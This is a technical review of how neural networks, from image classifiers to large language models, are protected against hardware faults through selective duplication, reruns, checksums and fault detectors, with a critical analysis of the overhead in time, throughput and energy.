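Missing a third of those images matters less for a lasting fault than for a soft error, which is gone by the next inference. Every harmful fault in the experiment also affected at least one image that the test flagged, so the system can still find a lasting fault when such an image arrives. Rerunning the same image wouldn't expose a wrong weight, so Turco and colleagues instead run stored test images with known answers. Each test image takes one inference and adds about 5.5% overhead. With five test images, the overhead is about 28% and the system detects 87% of harmful faults. With 21, it detects 92.5%, but the overhead is about 116%, more than that of running every inference twice.

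Another way to catch confident wrong answers is to look at all the scores instead of only the top two. *ESupNNet* trains a small second network to do this. In one example, a flipped bit made a digit classifier read a handwritten 5 as a 7. The other scores didn't fit a genuine 7, because the score for "6" was among the highest of the ten when it is normally the lowest.

For ResNet-50, the second network caught 92.3% of the misclassifications caused by single flipped bits in stored parameters. It wrongly flagged 3.8% of correct answers and increased the number of parameters by 0.86%. The recommended response is to reload the parameters before running the inference again.

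The false-alarm rate in use could be higher than 3.8%, because the training and test data left out images that ResNet-50 misclassifies without a fault. Those images make up about 19% of its ImageNet test images and may also have unusual patterns of scores. For MobileNetV3, a smaller network, the rate was already 12%. The experiments also covered only errors in stored parameters, so they don't show how well the method would detect errors in a multiplier.

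### Duplicating feature maps to catch what reruns miss

If an error starts in a duplicated feature map, comparing the two copies reveals it, even if the network goes on to answer "truck" with 99% confidence. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore combine reruns with a small set of permanently duplicated maps.

Suppose fault injection produces 1,000 wrong answers, and a threshold would trigger a rerun for 950 of them. The engineers rank the feature maps by their contribution to the other 50, then duplicate maps from the top of the list until they have covered all 50. A map whose errors only change close calls doesn't need a duplicate, because the reruns already cover it. The ΔLoss metric is especially useful here because so few wrong answers are left to count.

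The overhead has two parts that multiply. If duplicated maps add a share *m* to each run and the system repeats a share *q* of inferences, the total is

overhead = (1 + m)(1 + q) − 1 = m + q + mq.

The last term arises because the rerun includes the duplicated maps too. If both shares are 20%, the overhead is 44%, not 40%.

The researchers repeated the calculation for thresholds from 0 to 1. At a threshold of 0, the system repeats no inferences, so duplicated maps have to provide all the coverage. At 1, it repeats nearly every inference and needs no duplicated maps. For nearly complete coverage, either extreme takes close to 100% more computation, but a threshold in between can take much less.

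Mahmoud and colleagues chose the best threshold for each network, aiming to cover every harmful error in the analysis images. On the held-back images, the combination covered 99.78% of harmful errors with about 48% more computation on average, and about 21% more for ResNet50. The 48% is a geometric mean, which gives less weight to the networks with the highest overhead than an ordinary average would. AlexNet was one of those networks, and according to Mahmoud's thesis, only one threshold, 0.95, kept its overhead below 100%.

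This is a strong result for ResNet50. Raising coverage from 90% to 99.78% cuts missed errors from one in ten to about one in 450, while overhead rises from 9% to 21%. But the result applies to single bit flips in activations, and it depends on the same coverage calculation as the reruns. If that calculation used fault-free gaps, the engineers would have counted some confident wrong answers as already covered and might not have duplicated the maps that caused them.

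### Predicting vulnerability before the network runs

A gap test can't begin until the network has finished. Xue and colleagues instead predict beforehand which inputs and layers are vulnerable, so the system can adjust its protection during the first run.

The predictor is a graph neural network, which works on nodes and the links between them. One node represents the input image, and each of the others represents a layer. The links follow the flow of data through the main network. Each node starts with a short list of numbers, which the system gets by using max pooling to shrink the image or the layer's weights. The predictor then updates each node three times using information from its neighbours and labels it vulnerable or not. The labels can change between inferences because the image changes, even though the weights stay the same.

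To produce training examples, the researchers flipped bits in an image or in a layer's arithmetic results and measured the loss of accuracy. They labelled an item vulnerable if its loss was above average. The predictor was more than 95% accurate on several of the tasks, and better at recognising vulnerable items than safe ones. This is preferable because misjudging a safe item only wastes some work, whereas missing a vulnerable one leaves it underprotected.

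Xue and colleagues used the predictions to switch checksums, rather than duplication, on and off. They compared this adaptive scheme with full protection, which applied checksums to every input and layer, and with a fixed scheme that always protected the same vulnerable layers. The adaptive scheme kept accuracy under faults close to that of full protection. It needed 59.19% fewer extra operations than full protection on average, and 42.12% fewer than the fixed scheme.

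The 42.12% average covers tests with 1 to 20 faults per run. With a single fault, probably the most realistic case for soft errors, the saving over the fixed selection ranged from 4% for AlexNet on small photographs to 82% for AlexNet on aerial images.

These operation counts also seem to leave out the predictor. For LeNet with one fault, the paper reports 17,770 extra operations for the adaptive scheme, but the predictor alone needs 88,500 MACs. Protecting everything takes only 47,720 operations, so by this measure LeNet would be better off without a predictor. For YOLO, the predictor's 933,000 MACs, at two operations each, would offset about three-quarters of the operations saved relative to the fixed selection. For ViT-B, a much larger image classifier, the predictor would offset only about a tenth.

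The running times do include the predictor. The table gives them in milliseconds per image, with one injected fault.

| Network | Unprotected run | Added by full checksums | Added by predictor | Added by adaptive checksums | Total time saved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LeNet | 1.164 | 0.179 | 0.047 | 0.068 | 4.8% |
| AlexNet, small photographs | 1.424 | 0.214 | 0.057 | 0.101 | 3.4% |
| AlexNet, aerial images | 2.498 | 0.352 | 0.096 | 0.160 | 3.3% |
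| YOLO | 11.646 | 1.621 | 0.310 | 0.565 | 5.6% |
| ViT-B | 48.000 | 2.735 | 0.431 | 0.740 | 3.1% |

The scheme saves only 3% to 6% of the total time because checksums already take little time. The baseline is full checksum protection, so the comparison doesn't show how much time the predictor saves over a fixed selection of layers, which would need no predictor.

Batching vulnerable images separately from safe ones can reduce the added time further. In a mixed batch, the system may have to protect every image because of a few vulnerable ones. Xue and colleagues run the predictor first and use it to sort the images into separate batches. For YOLO with 64 images per batch, this cut the added time from 0.074 to 0.060 milliseconds per image. The gap test can't sort images in advance because it needs the network's output, but a system could collect the images that need a rerun and process them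 together if the delay is acceptable.

The predictor could be more useful with duplication than with checksums. Running a layer twice roughly doubles that layer's time, so each correct decision to skip a duplicate would save far more time than skipping a checksum. The predictor itself takes about 1% to 4% of the main network's running time. Xue and colleagues describe the method as compatible with triple modular redundancy, but they measured it only with checksums.

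## What does duplication cost in time, throughput and energy?

Combining reruns with duplicated feature maps adds 20.8% to ResNet50's MACs, but an engineer can't tell from that figure how much slower the network will run or how much more electricity it will use. Extra MACs are a measure of work, and the count is the same on any hardware. The other costs depend on the machine:

- Latency is the time from an input's arrival to the answer.
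- Throughput is the number of inferences the system completes per second.
- Energy per inference is the average power multiplied by the running time.
- Chip area is the silicon that the protection takes up. The manufacturer pays for it on every chip, even if the user rarely turns the protection on.

A scheme can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### From extra work to lost throughput

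When a processor is already busy all the time, any extra work takes the place of useful work. If the overhead is written as a fraction, then

throughput with protection / throughput without it = 1 / (1 + overhead).

An overhead of 20.8% reduces throughput to 1/1.208, or about 0.83, of its original value, a drop of 17%. The table applies the formula to the MAC counts that Mahmoud and colleagues report for image networks.

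| Scheme | Harmful errors covered | Extra MACs | Throughput lost at full load |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reruns only, average | 90% | 17% | 15% |
| Reruns and feature maps, ResNet50 | nearly all | 20.8% | 17% |
| Reruns and feature maps, average | nearly all | 48% | 32% |
| Feature maps only, average | 90% | 62% | 38% |
| Full duplication | all, in principle | 100% | 50% |

Maintaining the same throughput requires extra hardware in proportion to the overhead. A company that serves its users with 100 fully loaded processors would need about 121 at an overhead of 20.8%, 148 at 48% and 200 with full duplication.

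A processor that sits idle between inputs may lose no throughput to duplication. Suppose a camera delivers 30 frames a second, one every 33 milliseconds, and the network takes 20 milliseconds per frame. If partial duplication adds 48% more work, the network takes 29.6 milliseconds. Each result comes 9.6 milliseconds later, but the processor finishes before the next frame arrives, so the system still handles 30 frames a second. Full duplication takes 40 milliseconds, which limits the system to 25 frames a second.

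Reruns make latency uneven. Most frames in this example would still take 20 milliseconds, but a close call would take 40, so the next frame would have to wait. The computer would soon catch up, unless several close calls came in a row. The average overhead of 17% is useful to someone buying servers, but a braking system with a fixed deadline has to allow for two full runs on any frame, just as it would with full duplication.

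### Arithmetic that fits in while the chip waits for data

The throughput formula assumes that arithmetic limits the processor's speed. Often the multipliers are idle much of the time because data is still arriving from memory, and a second copy of the calculation can run during that idle time.

Whether a layer leaves its multipliers waiting depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory:

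arithmetic intensity = operations / bytes moved.

Kosaian and Rashmi compare a layer's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs per byte of data moved, with the chip's peak arithmetic rate divided by its memory bandwidth. One multiply-accumulate (MAC) counts as two operations. NVIDIA's T4, a GPU designed for inference, can perform 65 trillion 16-bit operations and move 320 billion bytes per second, so its ratio is about 203. On the T4, a layer with an intensity below 203 takes longer to move its data than to do its arithmetic.

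A fully connected layer with 2,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has 2 million weights, which occupy 4 million bytes in 16-bit format. For a single input vector, each weight is used in one MAC, so the layer performs 4 million operations and its intensity is about 1. At the T4's peak rates, fetching the weights takes 12.5 microseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.06. If the GPU fetches and calculates at the same time, the layer takes as long as the slower of the two.

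| Case | Moving data (µs) | Arithmetic (µs) | Layer takes (µs) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One input, no copy | 12.5 | 0.06 | 12.5 |
| One input, copy uses the weights already fetched | 12.5 | 0.12 | 12.5 |
| One input, copy fetches the weights again | 25.0 | 0.12 | 25.0 |
| 256 inputs, no copy | 17.3 | 15.8 | 17.3 |
| 256 inputs, copy uses the data already fetched | 17.3 | 31.5 | 31.5 |

In the second row, the GPU does twice the arithmetic in the same time. In the third row, the copy reloads its data, so the layer takes twice as long even though the multipliers are almost idle. With a batch of 256 inputs, the GPU uses each weight it fetches in 256 MACs, so the multipliers have little idle time and duplication makes the layer 82% slower.

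A full copy doubles a layer's operations without moving more data, so it adds running time unless the layer's arithmetic intensity is below half the chip's ratio of compute throughput to memory bandwidth. On a T4, that threshold is about 100. A layer with an intensity of 150 spends more time moving data than computing, but duplicating it would still add 48% to its running time.

ResNet-50 has layers above and below that threshold. Kosaian and Rashmi calculate intensities from 1 to 511 for its layers on high-definition images, processed one at a time. The network as a whole has an intensity of 122 at that resolution and 72 on the much smaller images that researchers normally use for testing. Smaller networks tend to leave more spare compute for duplication. Two that Facebook uses for recommendations have an intensity of about 7 on single inputs, which rises to between 70 and 109 in batches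 of 256.

Multipliers are generally idle more often in newer chips. The T4 performs 5.9 times as many 16-bit operations per second as its predecessor, the P4, but has only 1.7 times the memory bandwidth. The ratio of compute to bandwidth therefore rose from 58 to 203 operations per byte. The Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for robots and vehicles, has a ratio of 235 in 8-bit arithmetic.

Which layers to duplicate can depend on whether overhead is measured in MACs or in time. When it is measured in MACs, a feature map's size cancels out of the ratio of benefit to overhead. When it is measured in time, size no longer cancels if the extra MACs take no time in one layer and full time in another. An engineer with a limit on running time should measure how much duplication slows each layer, then use those times to choose what to duplicate.

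### When idle multipliers don't help

*An End-to-End DNN Inference Framework for the SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic MPSoC* provides a measured example of a layer that mostly waits.

In the 2025 paper, a small fully connected network processed one input at a time on SpiNNaker2, a research chip with many small processors. The first layer took 323 microseconds. On average, fetching weights took 192 microseconds and multiplication took 29, or 9% of the total. Repeating the multiplication with the weights already on the chip should therefore add no more than 9% to the layer's time. Repeating both the fetch and the multiplication would add about 68%.

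A duplicate computation needs space for its results. Kosaian and Rashmi duplicated matrix multiplications inside each GPU thread so that both copies shared the same data. Their first version kept a second full set of running totals, which doubled the registers each thread needed for its outputs. Since a GPU has a fixed number of registers, fewer groups of threads could run at once, and the program slowed down significantly.

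The second version added the copy's results into four registers per thread and compared that total with the sum of the original outputs. This solved most of the register problem, but the extra multiplications still competed with the originals on large matrices. For square matrices in 16-bit format, the intensity is a third of the matrix's width. The overhead rose sharply starting at a width of 512, where the intensity is 171. That is below the T4's ratio of 203 but well above half of it, so the simple rule predicts the slowdown. The overhead exceeded 70% for the two largest sizes.

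Copied filters add memory traffic, because the GPU normally has to fetch their weights and store their feature maps. The copies share the layer's input, but if the layer spends most of its time fetching weights, adding 10% more filters could make it take nearly 10% longer.

Extra filters can also add little overhead when they use hardware capacity that would otherwise be wasted. Matrix hardware works on blocks of fixed size, and Kosaian and Rashmi pad each dimension of a matrix to a multiple of eight. A layer with 60 filters would then run as if it had 64, so four copies could replace the padding. A small layer may also leave whole sections of a GPU idle.

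None of this spare capacity is available for duplication if the operator uses it for other work. When a data centre raises its throughput by grouping requests into large batches or running several programs on one GPU, duplication increases the running time by about the same proportion as it increases the MAC count.

### What the Jetson measurements cover

Mahmoud and colleagues timed their protected networks on a Jetson AGX Xavier, averaging the results over 1,000 runs. They processed one image at a time because waiting to fill a batch could make a real-time system miss its deadline. Protection increased running time by an average of 1.6% on the board's GPU and 7.7% on its CPU. For ResNet50 on the GPU, the increase was 4.6%.

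The timing test covered only the duplicated feature maps, so the 4.6% leaves out the time the combined scheme spends on inference reruns. The 20.8% increase in MACs includes both. The paper's abstract gives the two figures side by side, which makes it look as if the GPU did more than three-quarters of the extra work without taking longer.

The missing part could be large. If the system repeats a share *q* of inferences, and each repeat takes as long as the first run, the full increase in time is

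(1 + 0.046)(1 + q) − 1.

The paper doesn't give *q* for ResNet50 at this setting, and the full increase in time depends on it. If the system repeats 10% of inferences, the duplicated maps must add 9.8% more MACs to reach the total of 20.8%. The GPU would then have hidden about half of the time the maps take, and the full increase would be 15%. If the system repeats 15%, the maps add only 5% more MACs. The GPU would then have hidden almost none of their time, and the full increase would be 20%, close to the 20.8% increase in MACs.

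The measurements show that copying a modest number of filters adds little time on this board, but they don't show how much of the extra computation ran without adding any time. On an image that needs a rerun, ResNet50 would take about 2.09 times as long as it does without protection.

The difference between the GPU and the CPU is easier to interpret because both ran the same protected networks. A GPU has far more arithmetic units, and processing a single image often leaves many of them idle. Mahmoud and colleagues list other factors that could change the result, including the batch size, the number format and the software library version. An engineer would need to repeat the test on the intended device, with the reruns included.

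### Hidden work still uses energy

An operation uses electricity even if it adds no time. In the earlier tests of reduced-precision copies, one program took 0.1% longer but used 24% more energy. Mahmoud and colleagues don't report energy, so we can't tell from the small increases in time on the Jetson how much their scheme would drain a battery.

Tedeschi and colleagues do report it for Safe-NEureka, the satellite accelerator whose redundant mode used 88% to 123% more energy than the original design. For one convolutional layer, they also give the time and power in both of its modes:

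| Design and mode | Time (µs) | Power (mW) | Energy (µJ) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original accelerator, no protection | 20.4 | 218.5 | 4.45 |
| Safe-NEureka, fast mode | 21.4 | 234.7 | 5.0 |
| Safe-NEureka, redundant mode | 38.9 | 241.7 | 9.4 |

Nearly all the extra energy comes from the longer running time. Power is only 11% higher than in the original, because all the multipliers work in every mode. The redundant mode needs twice as many multiplication cycles as the fast mode, but its running time doesn't quite double because loading the input takes no longer.

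On this layer, the redundant mode uses 88% more energy than Safe-NEureka's own fast mode and 111% more than the original accelerator. The fast mode itself uses about 12% more energy than the original and takes 5% longer, partly because three copies of the control circuit run in both modes. Being able to switch modes therefore adds time and energy to every job.

Switching modes is worthwhile if few jobs are critical. If a satellite runs a tenth of its work in the redundant mode, and that work resembles this layer, the average job takes 14% longer and uses 22% more energy than on the original accelerator. Running everything in the redundant mode would take 91% longer and use 111% more energy.

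In simulations of two small image networks, the redundant mode took 77.5% longer than the fast mode on one and 95% longer on the other. Engineers who want a single planning figure should probably assume that time and energy both double.

### Paying in chip area instead

Safe-NEureka stays small because it uses half of its existing multipliers for the duplicate computation. Adding a second set of multipliers instead would avoid most of the delay but make the chip much larger. Aphelios, the partly duplicated accelerator described earlier, falls between these two designs in size, with about 31% more area. According to Tedeschi and colleagues, it runs only 11% slower, but it rechecks only some of its outputs.

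Researchers can compare designs that use extra chip area with designs that use extra time by holding either area or time constant. In *From Characterization to Microarchitecture*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave each design the same chip area and measured its performance overhead. They studied accelerators that use block floating point, a format in which a group of numbers shares one exponent. Full duplication had an overhead of 20% to 132%, depending on the network and the size of the multiplier grid. Running only the more sensitive layers twice reduced the overhead to between 10% and 70%.

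An overhead of 132% means that the network takes 2.32 times as long, which is more than running it twice would take. This can happen because the second copy has to fit in the same area, which leaves less hardware for the original calculation. The overhead was lowest where the grid was too large for the network to fill, because duplication took away multipliers that would have been mostly idle. Zhang and colleagues found that the relative overhead fell as the grids grew and the networks used a smaller share of them.

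The overlap between the two ranges doesn't show that selective duplication was ever slower than full duplication on the same network. The selective scheme protected early layers in the image networks, such as the first three convolutions in AlexNet, and its overhead depended strongly on how much arithmetic those layers contained. It also gave weaker protection than full duplication, especially at high fault rates.

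Zhang and colleagues' own design has an average overhead of 3.55%. It protects most of its arithmetic with checksums, but uses duplication in two places where it adds little overhead. The circuits that add exponents finish long before the multipliers, so they perform each addition twice and compare the results. The circuits that convert between number formats take up only 0.2% of the chip, so the design includes two of each.

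Even these small overheads depend on the size of the chip. On a grid of 128 by 128 multipliers, the protection adds less than 2% to the area and about 3% to the power. On a grid of 16 by 16, it adds between 9% and 17% to the area and more than 22% to the power, because the checking circuits take up a larger share of the chip.

### Moving the copy to another processor

*Emulated Integrity Replica* uses the ordinary processor beside the accelerator to recheck the top 30% of a layer's MACs, which cuts the accelerator's pause from 530 to 170 microseconds. But the layer's original calculation takes 43.5 microseconds, so even the shorter pause is about four times as long.

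The processor is the bottleneck because it takes about 0.14 microseconds per MAC, while the accelerator takes about 0.011. In the time the accelerator takes to compute all 4,096 MACs in the layer, the processor can recheck only 311 of them, or 7.6%.

Both pauses are calculated from these speeds, not timed. The 530 microseconds excludes the 311 MACs that the processor can check while the accelerator is still running, but the 170 microseconds includes them. Excluding them from both would reduce the shorter pause to about 128 microseconds. Selection would then look slightly better, although the accelerator would still be idle for about three times as long as it ran.

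For a convolutional layer in the same study, however, the processor took 143 microseconds and the accelerator took 270, so the processor could have rechecked the whole layer without causing a delay. The approach therefore suits slow accelerators with a fast, idle processor nearby.

Duplicating the accelerator's circuits would have avoided the wait, but it took 2 to 2.25 times the area and raised the average power from 2.98 to 5.79 watts. These figures cover only the reconfigurable part of the chip, where the accelerator sits. They leave out the energy the processor uses for rechecking, so they overstate the saving from rechecking instead of duplicating.

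Saving the accelerator's state for recovery takes a further 31 milliseconds, more than 700 times as long as running the layer. The paper describes these saves as periodic in one place and as a response to rare faults in another. Saving the state after every layer would take far more time than the rechecking.

### Moving the copy to idle time

When many GPUs work on one model, they spend part of their time waiting for each other. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SpareTrain*, use that time to duplicate the training of large language models. Their system checks every operation, with an overhead of 3% to 14% compared with unprotected training. In tests on up to 32 NVIDIA H200 GPUs, its throughput was 12% to 35% higher than that of plain duplication.

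In one of the published tests, plain duplication cut training from 122 to 92 tokens per second, a loss of 25% rather than the 50% given by the throughput formula. The loss was smaller because the system repeated the arithmetic but not the communication between GPUs, which took up much of the time. SpareTrain raised the speed to 113 tokens per second.

Park and colleagues' method gets its redundant computation from two sources. The first is a memory-saving technique that training systems already use. Training runs the network forwards to get an answer, then works backwards through the layers to adjust the weights. The backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass, but storing all of them takes too much memory, so the system discards many and recomputes them later. The method compares the recomputed values with the original ones, so it gets a second copy with little extra arithmetic.

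The second source is idle GPU time. The system queues operations it has not yet checked and repeats them while a GPU is sending data or waiting for another GPU to finish. It keeps their data in memory until then. If the queue becomes too large, the system immediately repeats the shortest operations, which frees memory with the least delay. It then chooses a set of the remaining operations that fits into the next idle period.

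Inference has no backward pass and therefore no reason to recompute activations, so it lacks the first source and any second copy is extra work. It may still have the second source if the model is spread over several GPUs or if the multipliers are waiting for memory. The 3% to 14% overhead therefore can't be assumed to apply to inference.

Checks are also harder to delay in inference than in training. A training run lasts for weeks, and a check can finish a little late without harm if the system can still undo the affected step. In inference, the system has to finish the last check before it returns an answer, so it can use idle time for checks only if that time comes before the answer is due.

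## Does selective duplication work for large language models?

A large language model (LLM) generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. An early error can therefore affect everything that follows, so some steps are more worth duplicating than others. If a later step is duplicated, both copies may start from the same corrupted input.

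### How an error spreads through an answer

The model first processes all the tokens in the user's prompt together, a stage called prefill. For each token, every layer calculates two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. The GPU stores these in the key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process the prompt again. The model then scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one to start the answer. In the decode stage, the model takes that token as input, reads the cache, adds the token's keys and values, and scores the candidates for the next token. This repeats until the answer is complete.

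Suppose a prompt asks for the price of 3 tickets at £14 each. The model should write "14 × 3 = 42", but a fault turns the 3 into an 8. Every later step takes the 8 as input, so the model continues with "= 112", which is the correct answer to the wrong multiplication. Repeating that later step would give 112 again, so a comparison can reveal the fault only at the step where it occurred.

A fault can also leave the current token unchanged but corrupt the cache, which can change a much later token. Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, injected faults into four LLMs with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Fewer faults changed the output when they switched off the cache, so that the GPU recalculated the keys and values at every step. This shows that the cache carries errors forward, though running without it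 would be too slow for normal use.

Agents sometimes recover from a fault in later steps. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, flipped two bits in a random weight of models working as agents, which call software tools and act on the results. Depending on the model, agents still completed the task in 3% to 26% of the runs where a fault led to a malformed tool call. They never recovered when the model repeated a single token until it reached its length limit. In other runs, the agent issued a well-formed command with the wrong number. This error is hard to notice without a second calculation, and a second calculation that used the same wrong weight wouldn't reveal it.

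### Where errors do the most damage

*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) compared the stages of inference by injecting faults with a tool called LLMFI. The study tested Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-7B and Gemma-7B, which have 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters, on thirteen sets of questions: seven on reasoning, two multilingual, two on mathematics and two on programming. Each trial flipped one bit of a 16-bit number. A computation fault changed an activation just after the GPU calculated it, and a memory fault changed a stored weight.

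The researchers treated the processing of the prompt's last token, which produces the first token of the answer, as a separate stage from the rest of prefill. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, that a computation fault caused in each stage, averaged over the three models.

| Task | Accuracy without faults | Lost: fault in prefill | Lost: fault at first token | Lost: fault at a later token |
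|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 83.71% | 0.90 | 4.24 | 0.00 |
| ARC, science questions | 76.31% | 0.58 | 2.90 | 0.09 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 61.22% | 0.83 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| MATH500, harder mathematics | 23.33% | 1.07 | 1.58 | 1.25 |
| HumanEval, programming | 42.43% | 2.25 | 3.95 | 0.44 |
| MBPP, programming | 36.42% | 1.23 | 1.83 | 0.25 |

A fault at the first token did the most damage in all six tasks. For BoolQ and ARC, this is largely because the first token is the answer and the rest are not scored. In the mathematics tasks, the model has to write out its working, and a fault at a random later token did 60% to 80% as much damage as one at the first token.

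There are also many more later tokens than first tokens. If a GSM8K answer has 150 later tokens and a fault is equally likely at each step, they account for about 99% of the accuracy lost during generation, even though the first token is the most vulnerable single step. The programming results may understate the damage at later tokens, because the tests allowed up to 512 tokens and some faults occurred after a short program was already complete.

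Faults at some later tokens harm accuracy much more than faults at others. For one GSM8K question, Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at every fourth step from the 4th to the 64th. Accuracy stayed near 100% at most of these steps but dropped by up to 10% at two of them. The researchers suggest that steps like these produce tokens the reasoning depends on, such as numbers. If software could recognise these tokens in advance, it could duplicate only the steps that produce them, but the researchers call identifying such tokens an open problem.

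Vulnerability also varies within the model. An LLM consists of a stack of similar blocks, and errors in the last three or four reduced accuracy slightly more than errors in the others. On ARC, Phi's accuracy was between 81.3% and 82.2% with faults in its first 29 blocks, and about 80.3% with faults in the last three. The difference between the parts of a block was larger. Each block contains a layer that expands its input to a longer list of numbers and another, the down-projection, that shrinks it again. Faults in the last block's down-projection reduced accuracy on BoolQ by 7 to 10 points.

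Huang and colleagues argue that expansion spreads an error thinly, while shrinking concentrates it. Another possible reason is that the model adds the down-projection's output directly to the running values that later blocks use, so an error there goes through fewer calculations before it reaches the answer.

Other models have different weak points. When Chai and colleagues corrupted GPU instructions, the most vulnerable component was the output layer, which turns the model's final values into token scores. The weakest block in Llama 3.2-3B was the first, while Qwen3-0.6B had a weak block in the middle. A list of layers to duplicate is therefore unlikely to work for a different LLM. Many of the injected faults crashed the program. Flips in the lowest bits of a register caused a crash or similar failure about 17% of the time and silently changed the output less than 1% of the time.

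### Generating the first token twice

Because the first token is so vulnerable, Huang and colleagues propose generating it twice. The model processes the prompt, fills the cache and produces the first token. It then processes the prompt's last token again, using the same cache, to produce a second copy. If the two copies match, the model continues with the answer. If they differ, the system discards the inference and starts again, a step that triple modular redundancy would avoid.

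The method caught 82.20% of the harmful computation faults that the researchers injected during prefill and at the first token. It increased the time to the first token by only 3.37%, because the second pass processes one token instead of the whole prompt. With a short prompt, the second pass could nearly double that time, because the GPU has to fetch all the model's weights for each pass, and fetching them takes most of the time when there are few tokens to process. In an answer of 200 tokens, the extra pass adds about 0.5% or less to the total time.

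Most of the missed faults had corrupted the cache. If a fault during prefill distorts the stored values for "14" in the ticket question, both passes compute from the same distorted values and can produce the same wrong token. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) describes the same limit for single matrix multiplications, where recalculation can't reveal an error that was already in the input. Checking the cache by duplication would require processing the prompt twice.

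This may matter more than it appears to from the 82.20% figure. Huang and colleagues don't break that figure down by stage, but their accuracy results give some idea. Across the seven reasoning tasks, faults at the first token caused 79% of the accuracy lost in the two stages combined. A check that caught all of those faults and none of the others would therefore score about 79%, close to the actual 82.20%.

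That calculation assumes equal numbers of faults in the two stages. In a 1,000-token prompt, the last token accounts for about a thousandth of the arithmetic. If faults arise in proportion to arithmetic, almost all of them would affect the other 999 tokens, and their errors would reach the answer through the cache. A fault at the last token did nearly four times as much damage in the reasoning tasks, but such faults would still cause less than 1% of the total harm. For long prompts, coverage could therefore be far below 82%.

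The 82.20% also does not cover later tokens, because the test injected no faults there. This hardly matters for a multiple-choice question, but when the model writes a page of reasoning or a computer program, most of the generated text has no protection.

A server could check every token by running two copies of a request in the same batch and comparing their outputs. This might add little time when the GPU spends most of each step loading weights from memory. However, this is full duplication, not selective duplication, and on a busy server the second copy would take a place in the batch that would normally go to another user's request.

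### Choosing layers to protect

Huang and colleagues also tested protection for selected layers, but with checksums instead of duplicates. A checksum method compares sums that must agree if a matrix multiplication was correct. They applied it only to layers whose output is the same length as their input or shorter, such as the down-projection. These layers account for about 31% of the matrix-multiplication work in Phi and DeepSeek, and 32% in Gemma. Protecting them prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss caused by faults, depending on the model and task.

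The selection seems useful, but the best result, 90%, is less certain than it looks. It comes from Phi on GSM8K, where computation faults had reduced accuracy by only about 0.1 points, so there was very little loss to prevent. The 31% is the share of work protected, and the researchers didn't measure the added running time. Altenbernd and colleagues found that checksums on all the ordinary layers of three LLMs added about 6% to 13% to the running time. If the overhead shrinks in proportion to the protected work, selective checksums would add about 2% to 4%.

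Duplicating the same layers would add about 31% to the matrix-multiplication work and should catch at least as many arithmetic errors in them. This is an estimate, because no one appears to have published measurements of selective layer duplication during inference in a current LLM. The closest results are about training or stored weights.

During training, *TrainSDC* (2026) repeats the part of each block that calculates queries and keys, which determine how much each token attends to the others. Comparing the two results detected every injected error that directly corrupted the repeated values. Together with a second check on the rest of the block, the comparison flagged 71% of the faults injected into the forward pass of Llama 3.2-1B and 63% for Qwen3-0.6B. There was one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free training steps. This is good evidence that repeating part of an LLM block can work, but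 the models are small, and the results come from training, where the system can replay a step before it updates the weights. Park and colleagues also study training, but they duplicate every operation, so their work doesn't test selective duplication.

*Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories with Permutation Invariance Enabled Selective (PIES)* (2026) uses two versions of BERT, an older language model, in which each weight has one of two possible values. It stores three copies of the most important rows or columns of weights. Storing three copies of 5% to 20% of the weights requires 10% to 40% more memory. The scheme is for memory in which one bit in ten is wrong, and it doesn't check the arithmetic.

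### Repeating an answer that looks wrong

Instead of choosing parts of the model to duplicate, a system can look for signs of a fault in the output and repeat the work only when it finds them. The image classifiers described earlier used the gap between the top two probabilities. Jiao and Yu (2026), in *RetryTrigger*, use eleven measurements:

- the three highest token probabilities and the gap between the first two
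- the combined probability of the top ten tokens, and the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread
- four statistics that describe the distribution of the raw scores
- the time the step took

A classifier made of many small decision trees uses these to predict whether a fault has changed the output. To train it, Jiao and Yu ran each model with and without injected faults and labelled the runs whose output had changed. They checked the labels by hand so that a harmless rewording wouldn't count as an error.

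The seven models were T5-Small, RoBERTa, BioMedBERT, MiniMind, Opt and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. The largest has 7 billion parameters. RoBERTa and BioMedBERT give a single prediction instead of generating text. The method reduced silent data corruption by an average of 92.97% when one bit was flipped per run, and by 89.90% when two were flipped.

When the classifier suspects a fault, the system discards the first result and accepts the second without checking it or comparing the two. The paper describes repeating only the current step in one place and the whole inference in another. Either way, the classifier has to recognise the fault from a single run. That is easy when the fault produces infinity or an invalid number, and Jiao and Yu report that most of the harmful faults did. A much simpler test for invalid numbers might therefore have caught many of them. The average is weaker evidence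 of how well the method detects faults that produce a plausible but wrong token, like the 8 in the ticket example.

Jiao and Yu report an overhead of 4.12%, but this is the share of runs the system repeated, not the added time. Every test run contained an injected fault, and 3.88 of the 4.12 percentage points were repeats of runs with wrong outputs. Real faults are rare, so in practice the system would repeat only about 0.24% of runs, nearly all of them false alarms.

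Most of the added time comes from calculating the measurements, which the system does on every run. The paper's timings cover two versions of the method for models that write text, one that checks each token as it appears and one that checks the whole answer at the end. The percentages below are calculated from those timings.

| Model | Time added, checking each token | Time added, checking at the end |
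|---|---:|---:|
| MiniMind | 12% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 38% | 161% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 45% | 159% |
| T5-Small | 103% | 39% |
| Opt | 180% | 458% |
| RoBERTa (one prediction) | n/a | 132% |
| BioMedBERT (one prediction) | n/a | 157% |

For Opt, RoBERTa and BioMedBERT, running the model twice and comparing the results would have been faster. Faster code might reduce the time these measurements take, since they are simple statistics. But for the Qwen models, each token requires statistics over about 152,000 scores.

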